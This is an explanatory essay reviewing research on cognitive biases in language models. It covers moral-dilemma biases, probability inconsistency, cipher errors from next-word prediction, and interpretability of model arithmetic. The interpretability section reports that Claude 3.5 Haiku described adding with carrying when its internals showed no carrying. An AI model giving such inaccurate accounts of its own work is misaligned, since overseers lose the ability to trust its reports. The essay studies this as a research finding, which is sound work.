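Some model biases are exaggerated versions of human ones, and others have no human counterpart. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report both kinds in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 13 moral dilemmas to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to 285 people in the United States (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The dilemmas included whether to allow assisted suicide and whether to expose unethical practices.

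People often prefer doing nothing to taking action, even when acting would do more good. Psychologists call this omission bias, and the models showed it more strongly than the people did. The models also tended to answer "no", however the researchers worded the question.

These two tendencies are easy to confuse because either could lead a chatbot to answer "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" But if the question is "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", a model that favours inaction will say yes, and a model that favours "no" will still say no. The second model will therefore advise against both reporting the colleague and keeping quiet, depending on the wording. The human participants did not show this bias towards "no". In a further experiment with everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the models again showed both biases and the people showed neither.

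Probability estimates can also depend on which way round the question is. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models how likely a plan was to succeed and, separately, how likely it was to fail. They used 60 scenarios and scored each pair of answers as

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Fourteen models had positive scores, which the paper interprets as optimism. It calls the two exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pessimistic. But the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so success and failure count equally. A model that assigns 60% to success and 50% to failure scores +10, and so does a model with the more pessimistic estimates of 50% for success and 60% for failure.

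The scores show that the models' probability estimates are inconsistent. GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0, so its estimates for the two opposite outcomes added up to about 110% instead of 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −7.7, so its estimates added up to about 92%. Most of the models seem to give too much probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. The inconsistency appeared only when they had to come up with a probability themselves. When the scenario stated one, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, they repeated it.

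Cho and Koshiyama also tested five of the models on the rule of probability that people break in the Linda problem. The models broke it at most 10% of the time. They broke a less famous rule, that a probability should keep rising or keep falling as more evidence points the same way, between 27% and 47% of the time. Testing only for well-known human biases would have missed this more common error. The study did not compare the models with people, so we don't know whether people would do better.

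### Knowing the definition

People who can explain a concept clearly can usually use it, so we often test understanding by asking for an explanation. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference fails for language models. In its main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

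The argument depends on the idea that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and write faulty haikus, so one good question can reveal the problem. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept could answer all of them correctly. If a model passes the keystone but still misapplies the concept, they call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

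In a test on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time at each of two tasks, producing an example of it and editing one. They were also wrong just over a quarter of the time when asked whether something was an example, where guessing would be wrong half the time.

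These failure rates are high, but the claim that no person would fail this way is partly an assumption. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, and someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy may not spot it in a stranger's account of an argument. To know how unusual the models are, we would need to give the same tasks to people who had just defined the concepts correctly. The rhyme example is more convincing, since a person who knew the rule and could hear that the words did not rhyme would probably have chosen another word.

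If models fail where people would not, users will also find it hard to predict when to trust them. We can safely assume that a colleague who solves a hard statistics problem can work out a percentage, but the same assumption about a chatbot may be wrong. Bini and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan that many models, especially very capable ones such as GPT-4, do badly on tasks where people expect them to do well. This may be another reason why model errors looked random in the Schneier on Security article, since people expect errors to follow the same rules as human mistakes.

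Describing the errors as human-style could make this worse. Someone who thinks a chatbot has human biases might sensibly remove a misleading number from a question, but would have no reason to ask for moral advice twice, with the question reversed the second time.

### Would it be a bias in a person?

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad takes a cognitive bias in people to be a departure from a genuine standard of good reasoning. Many philosophers doubt that such standards apply to language models, which may not be conscious or have any control over what they do. Thorstad therefore proposes a substitute definition for models, under which a behaviour is a cognitive bias if it would be one in a person.

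Thorstad's definition does not require that people actually behave that way. A person who advised against both reporting a colleague and keeping quiet would be reasoning badly, so a model that does this is biased under the definition, even though the human participants did not show the same bias. A model can therefore have a cognitive bias that people do not share, and evidence of bias alone does not show that its errors are human-like.

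Thorstad's main argument is that some of the biases researchers report in models would not be biases in people either. He applies it to the card task, using Oaksford and Chater's account, and then to availability and anchoring.

The claim that models show availability bias comes from a 2023 study by Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng. They trained GPT-3 to read descriptions of two drugs and sort them into five categories, one of which was "no interaction". They then replaced all the medical terms with "N/A". Because the descriptions now contained no information, they expected an unbiased model to choose each category 20% of the time. After training on all the data, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" 72% of the time.

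Thorstad replies that 85.2% of the drug pairs in the data did not interact. If you know that most pairs don't interact and know nothing about this one, "no interaction" is the best guess. Guessing that way would be using what you had learned, and 72% would if anything be too low. The 20% standard is also arbitrary, because it depends on how many categories the researchers used. If they had merged the four kinds of interaction into one, the "unbiased" figure for no interaction would have been 50%.

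This reply is persuasive for the fully trained model, but less so for the model trained on 100 examples, which chose "no interaction" about 98% of the time. If those examples had the usual mix of categories, that model relied too heavily on the majority category. So the data may contain a real bias, though not one that Lin and Ng's standard can identify.

The claim that models show anchoring comes from a 2022 study of code-writing models by Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt. They inserted a piece of code before each programming problem. This code often began like the correct solution but ended with misleading lines, such as ones that print a value when the problem required the program to return it. The models' accuracy fell, and their answers often included the misleading lines.

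Thorstad makes three points in the models' defence. First, the study has no evidence that the models started from the inserted code and adjusted it, which is what anchoring originally meant. Second, the inserted code resembled the correct solution, so it was relevant, and using relevant information is not a bias. In the same way, house buyers who offer more when the asking price is higher are learning from the price. Third, programmers rarely put misleading code in their own requests, so a model trained on ordinary examples has good reason to treat the inserted code as helpful.

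The last point fits ecological rationality well, since relying on the user's code is a good policy that fails in an unusual environment. But it does not fully justify the models' errors, because each problem also came with a description of what the program should do and examples of correct results. A programmer who copied lines that contradicted all of this would be trusting the inserted code too much, even if the mistake was understandable. Thorstad is right that Jones and Steinhardt did not set out to measure how much trust would be reasonable.

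He concedes that arguments like these may not explain away every alleged bias. He lists several he has not examined, including framing effects, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates, but does not say that any of them is real. The tendency to answer "no" looks hard for him to explain away, because the models' advice changes between two wordings of the same choice.

Thorstad also suggests that an apparent bias is more likely to be a sensible response to the problem when very different systems share it, since they would be unlikely to all make the same mistake. But language models learn from human writing, so they are not independent of humans, which weakens the argument.

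Even a real bias may not be worth removing. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* proposes choosing which biases to keep in a model based on how well they work in the world, the same test Gigerenzer would apply to people.

### Questions the models may have seen

Psychologists have published classic test questions such as the Linda problem many times, usually with the correct answer and an account of what most people say. A model trained on these texts may avoid the usual error because it has memorised the explanation, or repeat the error because it has memorised what participants chose. Memorisation can therefore hide a bias or create the appearance of one.

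Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used many classic questions, as did Bini and colleagues, which is a problem because models may have memorised the published answers. Memorisation might even contribute to the split between preferences and beliefs. Textbooks give the correct answers to belief questions but mostly report what people choose on preference questions, so a model that remembers more could become more rational on belief questions and more human on preference questions. The forecasting and investment tasks are less open to this objection because the models had to respond to particular charts.

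Researchers usually guard against memorised answers by writing new questions. The scenarios from Malberg and colleagues and from Knipper and colleagues are new, so a model can't just repeat memorised answers, although it may still recognise the type of test. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, changed the type of test as well. Kahneman and Tversky usually offered people two options, and found that they take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Payne gave five models original scenarios with three options that had the same average payoff but different levels of risk.

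The results depended heavily on the story's subject. In a story about a championship game, the models chose the safest tactic 89% of the time when the teams were level, and the riskiest one 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind. In a story about changing careers, the models were instead more cautious when facing a loss. In a story about a business merger, the wording made little difference. When Payne gave two of the models only the numbers, without a story, the effect disappeared.

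The championship result resembles the human bias, but the models may have been responding to a real difference between the two situations. With two minutes left and the scores level, the safe tactic guaranteed a half-point lead, while the riskiest gave a 25% chance of a two-point lead. The options were equal in average points, but a coach at the end of a final cares about winning, and a half-point lead is enough to win. A team that is 15 points behind has little to lose by taking a risk.

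New questions therefore solve one problem but can leave researchers without human results for comparison. Classic problems have decades of such results, whereas Payne's stories and most of the survey scenarios have none. Cheung and colleagues avoided this by giving their rewritten dilemmas to 474 new participants as well as to the models, which showed that people did not share the models' tendency to answer "no".

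## Where the errors come from: human text, the training task or limited computation

When a model and a person give the same wrong answer, the model may have learned it from people. A student who copies a neighbour's mistake has the same answer for a different reason, so copying would produce likeness of output without likeness of cause. But a model might also go wrong because of what its training rewarded, or because it had too little computation to do better. The three explanations make different predictions:

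| Explanation | Where errors should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Where people make the error, or write about people making it | Changing the text that the model learns from |
| Training task | Where the right answer is an unusual piece of text, even if people find the question easy | Making the task or the answer more common in training |
| Limited resources | Where the right answer takes more steps or more capacity | More computation or a larger model |

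### Copying from people

*Mimicry without understanding*, by Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih, tests how readily models pick up a preference from a description of what people do. The researchers told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. In the first study, they added that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery with equal chances of winning 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a guaranteed amount of one currency.

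The models tended to favour the currency that people preferred. When the certain amount equalled the lottery's value of 10, they took it in the preferred currency but not in the other in 37.5% of runs. When it was only 5, they did so in 17%. This may not be a mistake, since people might have had a good reason to prefer Tenits that the prompt left out.

The second study reversed the amounts, so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, 111 to 109 and 413 to 407. Anyone who values the currencies equally would make the same choices, because each pair has more Tenits than Tanas. The choices show only that people don't value a Tana at more than about 1.015 Tenits. But the models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's explanations always treated the choices as a sign that people prefer Tenits.

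The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the models, before listing the choices, that people "tend to treat them differently". A reader who trusted that sentence would look for a difference and notice that Tenits win every time. The study had no human participants, so we don't know how many people would draw the same conclusion.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also studied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose you would accept a coin toss that either wins you $6 or loses you $4, but refuse it if you could lose $5. You then weight losses between 1.2 and 1.5 times as heavily as gains, and the researchers take the average, 1.35, as your score.

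In one experiment, the models read about an invented study in which people were either loss-averse or the opposite, and the models' choices then shifted to match. The shift was almost the same whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583.

The researchers then used three real reviews of research on loss aversion, which estimate its strength in people at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. ChatGPT scored 1.79 after reading the abstract of the first review, 1.04 after the abstract of the last, and between the two after the abstract of the middle one. When it read the full papers, its scores ranged from 1.52 down to 1.08. Qwen read only the abstracts, and its scores fell much less, from 1.17 to 1.05.

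Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about bias could become self-fulfilling prophecies by making models more biased. Their experiment supports this only weakly. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so a model that followed the paper was also following its instructions.

ChatGPT scored 1.09 when it was given no paper, which is a further problem for the idea. By the same method, a player who maximised expected winnings and turned down the break-even bet would score 1.10. GPT-4o had almost certainly trained on a great deal of writing about loss aversion, so if such writing were enough to make a model loss-averse, its score should have been higher. The experiments therefore show that models copy from the prompt, but leave open how much bias they copy from their training text.

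### Pretraining or fine-tuning

A model could pick up human biases from the text used in pretraining, or later from fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which it learns from example instructions and answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated these two sources in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping fine-tuning examples between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on each of two sets of examples, three times with different random settings, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases, most of them from the survey by Malberg and colleagues.

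T5 and OLMo developed opposite biases when each was fine-tuned on its own set of examples. On a measure of belief bias that runs from −1 to 1, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. After the examples were swapped, most versions of T5 stayed positive and most versions of OLMo stayed negative. The biases should have reversed if the examples had caused the difference, so it seems that pretraining had already set the direction of each model's bias and fine-tuning brought it out.

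Pretraining had a modest effect across all 32 biases. The average distance between two models' sets of scores was 11% smaller when they shared their pretraining than when they did not, but only 4% smaller when they shared their fine-tuning examples. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

So the example answers are probably not the main source of these biases, at least in small models from a few years ago. The study did not isolate the later stage of post-training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. It also doesn't show whether the biases came from human authors, because OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in training text, and a bias from the task of predicting text would appear at the same stage as one from the text's content.

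### The habits of a text predictor

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues started from the training task, autoregression, which means predicting each word from the words before it. They asked what mistakes a system that had learned to do this would make, then looked for them. They predicted that a model would do better when the task it is given is common in its training text and when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They expected the probability of the question to matter less.

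Their argument uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term is how well the output fits the input, and the second is how probable the output is as a piece of text. One of their tests uses rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. In one coded sentence, some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded the phrase as "were changed for security reasons".

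In code, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq". A model that decoded "punagrq" perfectly would give "changed" zero probability, however common that word is. But suppose the model decodes imperfectly and estimates that the coded letters fit "chanted" only 20 times as well as "changed". If "changed" is 100 times as probable in that sentence, the odds favour the wrong word by 100 to 20, or 5 to 1.

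This would help to explain why GPT-4, tested in 2023, decoded 51% of probable sentences correctly but only 13% of improbable ones, which were jumbles such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Someone who worked through the code letter by letter would have little reason to do so much worse on the jumbles.

The task's frequency mattered even more. GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers correctly at least half the time when the shift was 1, 3 or 13 letters, the most common shifts online, and less than 3% of the time with any other shift. Decoding a shift of 12 is no more complicated than decoding a shift of 13, but it is over 100 times rarer. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

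The probability of the question had little effect on most tasks. The main exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model has to have learned because it can't work them out.

When GPT-4 could not decode a cipher, it seems to have produced text that is probable whatever the message says, rather than copying human errors. Given a message about a professor who had founded a university, with each letter shifted by 10 places, it produced "To be or not to be" and the lines that follow. It is unlikely to have learned this mistake from people who had made it.

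In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small models random strings of letters with no hidden message and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model chose some shifts more often than others, and those shifts differed between models. How often each shift appears online is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

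This error is almost the opposite of one that Tversky and Kahneman found. Their participants ignored how many engineers and lawyers there were and judged by the personality sketch, whereas GPT-4 favored a probable answer over the evidence. But relying on what is common is sensible when the evidence is unclear, as when we guess a smudged word in a letter. GPT-4's main fault may have been poor decoding rather than giving too much weight to probable sentences.

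McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models text to favour probable sentences, and anything that learns from statistics to do better on common tasks. They don't claim that only next-word prediction could have these effects. People also do better at tasks they have practised, so doing better on common tasks doesn't distinguish language models from people.

### Ciphers after GPT-4

In most of those tests, the models had to answer straight away. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words written in a shift cipher, one letter at a time. It averaged 32% accuracy this way, but without the letter-by-letter steps it got nothing right for most shift sizes.

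The model's accuracy varied in ways that point to more than one cause. It ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the word was, as the training task predicts. It generally fell as the shift got larger, as we would expect if every extra step were another chance to slip. It rose again between shifts of 20 and 25, apparently because the model could decode a shift of 25 by going forward one letter instead of back 25. Accuracy also jumped at 13, the most common shift online, although limited computation predicts the lowest accuracy there because a shift of 13 takes the most steps even by the shorter route.

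GPT-4 was almost perfect at an equivalent puzzle that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. Its trouble with the cipher had more to do with the form of the problem.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the original tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller than GPT-4's.

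The advantage of common tasks over rare ones mostly disappeared with o1, but it came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, o1 was better at putting words in alphabetical order than in reverse order when all the words began with *i*. It also used more tokens on some rare tasks. It was almost perfect at making acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

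Later models have improved further. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) report that o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, decoded 98.4% of words across all 25 shifts. This leaves little room for rare shifts to be harder. But the words all came from the most probable group, so we can't tell whether improbable answers still caused errors.

Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar tasks still caused difficulty. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) found that GPT-5 needed more tokens for small programs written in an unusual form than for those in the standard form, and was less accurate on them even when allowed more tokens. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may no longer have difficulty with problems this simple.

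### Whose resources are limited?

If models take shortcuts because their resources are limited, their errors share an important cause with ours. In *Moving LLM evaluation forward*, Polonioli (2025) argues for assessing models the way Simon and Gigerenzer assessed people. Running a model takes time, memory and money, so a slightly less accurate model that answers at once may be better for customer support. Polonioli also wants tests to resemble the work a model will do, because some human biases disappeared when psychologists used more natural problems.

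This is sensible advice about choosing and testing models, but it doesn't show that the models use heuristics. If a company buys a cheaper model because it is good enough, the company is satisficing. To apply the idea to the model, we would have to find a shortcut that reduces the model's computation. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so answering "walk" takes about as much as answering "drive". It can reduce its computation mainly by writing less.

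Limited capacity could also matter during training. A network with a fixed number of parameters has to handle every kind of text, so training may favour a rough rule that helps with many questions over an exact one that helps with few. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, propose a way to distinguish such shortcuts from copied ones. They call a model's use of a heuristic "instrumental" if it matches effort to the problem and "mimetic absorption" if the model picked the heuristic up from human text. An instrumental heuristic should appear mostly when the full solution takes a lot of computation, whereas an absorbed one should appear on easy and hard problems alike.

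Mukherjee and Chang first tried variations on the Linda problem with GPT-4 Turbo. The model never made the conjunction error when they only changed Linda's name. When they gave it a paragraph by someone with a particular interest and asked about the writer's job, it chose the job combined with the interest 73% of the time. When they asked who was more likely to have written the paragraph, this rose to 96%. None of these questions takes much computation, so they conclude that the model had absorbed the error. The training task could also explain the error, because a paragraph about gardening makes further words about gardening more probable.

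The other main test was a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. Suppose the fraction is 0.9. Even if everyone picks 100, the target is only 90, so nobody should pick more than 90. If everyone realises this, nobody should pick more than 81. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0, the usual textbook answer.

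Mukherjee and Chang told the models to stop after a certain number of rounds, and that all the other players were copies with the same instructions. After *n* rounds, the highest sensible number is 100 × 0.9ⁿ. A choice close to 0 suggests that a model has skipped the calculation and used the textbook answer. In some runs, the researchers also told the models that they could write more than 3,000 words. The average choices included these:

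| Rounds | Highest sensible number | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told it could write more | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53.1 | 25.5 | 34.3 | 43.9 |
| 11 | 31.4 | 8.6 | 27.2 | 26.8 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| 26 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

GPT-4 chose much lower numbers than GPT-4 Turbo. Mukherjee and Chang attribute this to Turbo's larger context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. But they estimate that about 4,000 tokens are enough to solve the problem, and GPT-4 had room for 8,192. Turbo was a newer model and may simply have been better at the calculation.

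Mukherjee and Chang see no clear pattern in the runs where the models were told in a message that they could write more, and for Turbo there is none. But with a fraction of 0.9, GPT-4's average rose at all six numbers of rounds they tried, as we would expect if it had been cutting its work short. The message gave GPT-4 no extra room to write, though, so the message may have worked as a hint to write out more steps.

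The shortcut of answering 0 is not a human habit. People who play this game choose a wide range of numbers, and the researchers think the models learned to answer 0 from explanations of the game. A model can therefore avoid a long calculation by taking an answer from human text, without making the mistake that people make.

### Not checking where information comes from

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, propose that models make errors because of weak metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), a cause that doesn't depend on limited capacity. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler has argued that people use the information in front of them well but are naive about its history and validity. Scholten and colleagues think models have the same weakness, which makes them rely on bad sources, give weight to repetition and neglect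 base rates (how common something is to begin with). They also expect models to decide by frequency and to draw wrong conclusions from data that come in groups.

They illustrate the effect of repetition with three collections of text about whether a government should increase military spending. The same four arguments in favour and the same two against appear in all three collections. Four more arguments against appear in only one collection each. Counting each argument once gives four in favour and six against, but counting every appearance gives 12 in favour and 10 against. A model that learned from frequency would therefore wrongly favour the increase.

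The proposal is theoretical, but it fits the finding that models gave a study of 43 people as much weight as a study of 10,583. This equal weighting may also result from the training task, because predicting text rewards a model for expecting what people often repeat, whether or not it is true. People are not trained to predict internet text, so those who ignore where their information came from do so for some other reason.

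### Which findings separate the explanations?

Much of the evidence for human-style errors fits all three explanations. A model might recommend walking to the car wash because people recommend walking short distances, because "walk" is a probable word after "50 metres", or because it answered without working through what the trip was for. The same goes for the coffee and stew questions in Studdiford and Lupyan's study. Other findings are more informative:

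| Finding | Copying human errors | Training task | Limited resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models recommend walking to the car wash | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Bias patterns follow pretraining more than fine-tuning examples | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Loss aversion follows the paper in the prompt | Fits | Fits | Does not explain it |
| GPT-4 decodes a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 | Does not explain it | Fits | Does not explain it |
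| GPT-4 decodes a shift of 25 better than a shift of 20 | Does not explain it | Does not explain it | Fits |
| Models answer "no" to both wordings of a moral dilemma | Does not explain it | Unclear | Does not explain it |

The training task fits the most rows of the table, partly because it is the most flexible explanation: almost any frequent answer can be called probable text after the fact. The cipher studies avoid this problem by estimating the probabilities with GPT-2, a separate, older model, and by counting how often each shift appears in a large collection of web pages. Nobody has done the equivalent for the tendency to answer "no".

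The explanations can all be partly right. In the cipher task alone, GPT-4's accuracy depended on both how common the problem was and how many steps it took.

### Do these errors count as heuristic?

The cipher errors meet most of the criteria in the section on heuristics. They are characteristic, because the probability of the hidden sentence predicts which messages the model will get wrong and often what its wrong answer will be. Favouring probable text also suits the environment in which the model learned, which we can describe without referring to the errors, and training serves as the selection process.

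Limited computation is a less certain explanation. Writing out the steps helped GPT-4 a great deal, so lack of computation was part of the problem. But o1 used much more computation and still did far worse on improbable sentences than on probable ones.

Copied biases are less like heuristics. A model that becomes loss-averse after reading an abstract saves no effort by doing so, and nothing suggests that loss aversion ever helped the model. It is reproducing a human bias, much as a translator can faithfully render a wrong sum without making an arithmetic mistake. The broader habit of preferring what people prefer is a better candidate for a heuristic, since it takes little effort and people often have good reasons for their preferences. This habit also weakened in the currency experiments when following it became expensive.

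### Training and evolution

Training resembles evolution in that both keep what works on average in a particular environment, without anyone planning the result. McCoy and colleagues use the comparison to explain their method. If we know what problem an animal had to solve, we can predict some of its abilities. For example, Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds and has to find them again, and it does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends less on stored seeds.

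Knowing how a system developed can help us predict some of its problems. The human spine comes from ancestors that walked on four legs, and holding it upright contributes to back pain. McCoy and colleagues see a language model's failure with ciphers as a similar mismatch, because the model learned to predict text and we are using it for a task in which the probability of the text should not matter.

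Natural selection and pretraining reward different things. An animal that repeatedly mistakes snakes for sticks is likely to die. If a web page in the training data gives a false date for a battle, the model does best by predicting the false date.

They also treat the costs of error differently. For our ancestors, missing a snake was worse than a false alarm. For each token, the penalty in pretraining is

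penalty = −log P(the token that actually came next)

If a model gave the actual next token a probability of 1%, the pretraining penalty is about 4.6 (using natural logarithms), whether the token was part of a drug dose or the colour of a hat. Pretraining therefore doesn't directly train a model to be more careful about dangerous mistakes. Post-training can, if the people or programs that grade the model's answers penalize some mistakes more than others, though they may also reward confident guessing. If a model's caution comes from unequal penalties, it should be much weaker before post-training than after.

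The most important difference for this argument is that models learn from text written by people who already had the heuristics. When a model and a person share a bias, the model may have learned it from us, so we can't infer that similar demands produced the bias in both. Biologists can make that kind of inference about flight when two species that are not closely related develop similar wings.

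The model is unlikely to have learned the cipher errors from people, so they avoid this problem. They are the best evidence here that training can produce its own shortcuts, as evolution and experience do in people. But for the same reason, we don't know that people make these errors.

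## What happens inside the model, and what longer reasoning changes

Even if we knew why a model had developed a shortcut, we would not know what steps the shortcut consists of. In work called interpretability, researchers can look for those steps inside the network, where they can read every number in the calculation. People often catch their own mistakes by thinking again, so researchers can also let a model reason for longer and see which errors go away.

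### Adding with many narrow rules

Arithmetic is a good place to start because we know how people learn to do it on paper. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined whether four models, including two versions of Llama 3, had memorised the answers to short sums such as "226 − 68 =" or learned a general method.

To find the parts of the network that matter, researchers ran a model on one sum and replaced the activity of a single component with its activity on a different sum, such as 21 + 17. If the replacement makes the right answer much less likely, the component is important. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to produce the right answers.

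Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it made every answer in that range more likely. Such a rule can't solve a sum alone, but several together can. Here is a simplified version for 226 − 68, with three made-up rules that each give a point to every number that fits:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Points |
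|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 161 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The model gets the right answer even though no single rule works out the whole difference. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still got many of the covered sums right because other rules supported the same answer.

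Researchers disagree about how to describe this method, which is neither memorisation nor what schools teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by combining these points, much as Nanda's small network combined rotations. Nikankin and colleagues think such findings capture only part of the mechanism, but they acknowledge that they looked for kinds of rules that people can recognise. A neuron that is active whenever a rotation stops at a certain angle could look like a separate rule for answers ending in 8.

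### Are these rules heuristics?

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", but it works differently from take-the-best, which stops at the first useful clue. The model applies all its rules at once and adds up their effects, which is closer to the multiple regression that take-the-best was compared with. It also uses about the same amount of computation for every sum, so the rules don't reduce computation when it answers. "Heuristic" here means a narrow rule that helps with some inputs, not necessarily a shortcut that people use.

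The rules may instead save space, because a network has a limited number of parameters and a table of every pair of numbers up to 1,000 would need about a million entries for each operation. People solve the same problem by memorising about a hundred one-digit sums and learning to carry.

Different methods should also lead to different mistakes. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will get 242 for 226 − 68 instead of 158. In the made-up example, losing the first rule would leave 128, 158 and 188 tied, so the model might be wrong by 30 for reasons unrelated to borrowing.

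*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) identifies another source of error that people avoid when they add on paper. Models write numbers from left to right, but carrying goes from right to left. For example, 147 + 252 is 399, but 147 + 255 is 402. A model that writes one digit at a time has to choose between 3 and 4 for the first digit before it has written the ones column, which determines the correct choice.

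### A false account of a correct answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the network, used it to work out how components affected one another, and checked the results by changing activity in the real model.

Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding roughly 36 to roughly 60 and getting a number near 92. The other computes the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. If "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, only 95 fits both results.

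The second path uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do. The model also uses this table in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One component for 6 + 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, because adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of that volume. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

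When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Inside the model, they found the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do them without that guide.

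People also give false accounts of their own thinking. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which people wrote an essay against their own opinion, believing they had freely chosen to. Their opinions moved towards the position in the essay, but when the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behaviour using ideas about what would plausibly cause it, so their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

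This describes the model's answer well, since carrying is a plausible explanation for a correct sum. One difference is that people's theories are about people, whereas the model described human arithmetic when explaining its own. The human evidence is also mostly about what influences attitudes and judgements. Someone who has just carried a 1 can usually report it, and critics of Nisbett and Wilson have argued that people have access to some of their mental processes. So the comparison shows that both people and models can explain themselves wrongly, but not that the processes they fail to describe are similar.

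A model can use a shortcut and the proper steps at the same time. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated components for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas components with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. A model might process the car wash question similarly, with one path from the short distance to "walk" and another from the purpose of the trip to "drive".

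The researchers chose these examples from their successes. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Turning a bias down from inside

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They covered four groups: judgement biases such as anchoring, effects of how information is presented, social stereotypes, and response habits such as choosing the first option.

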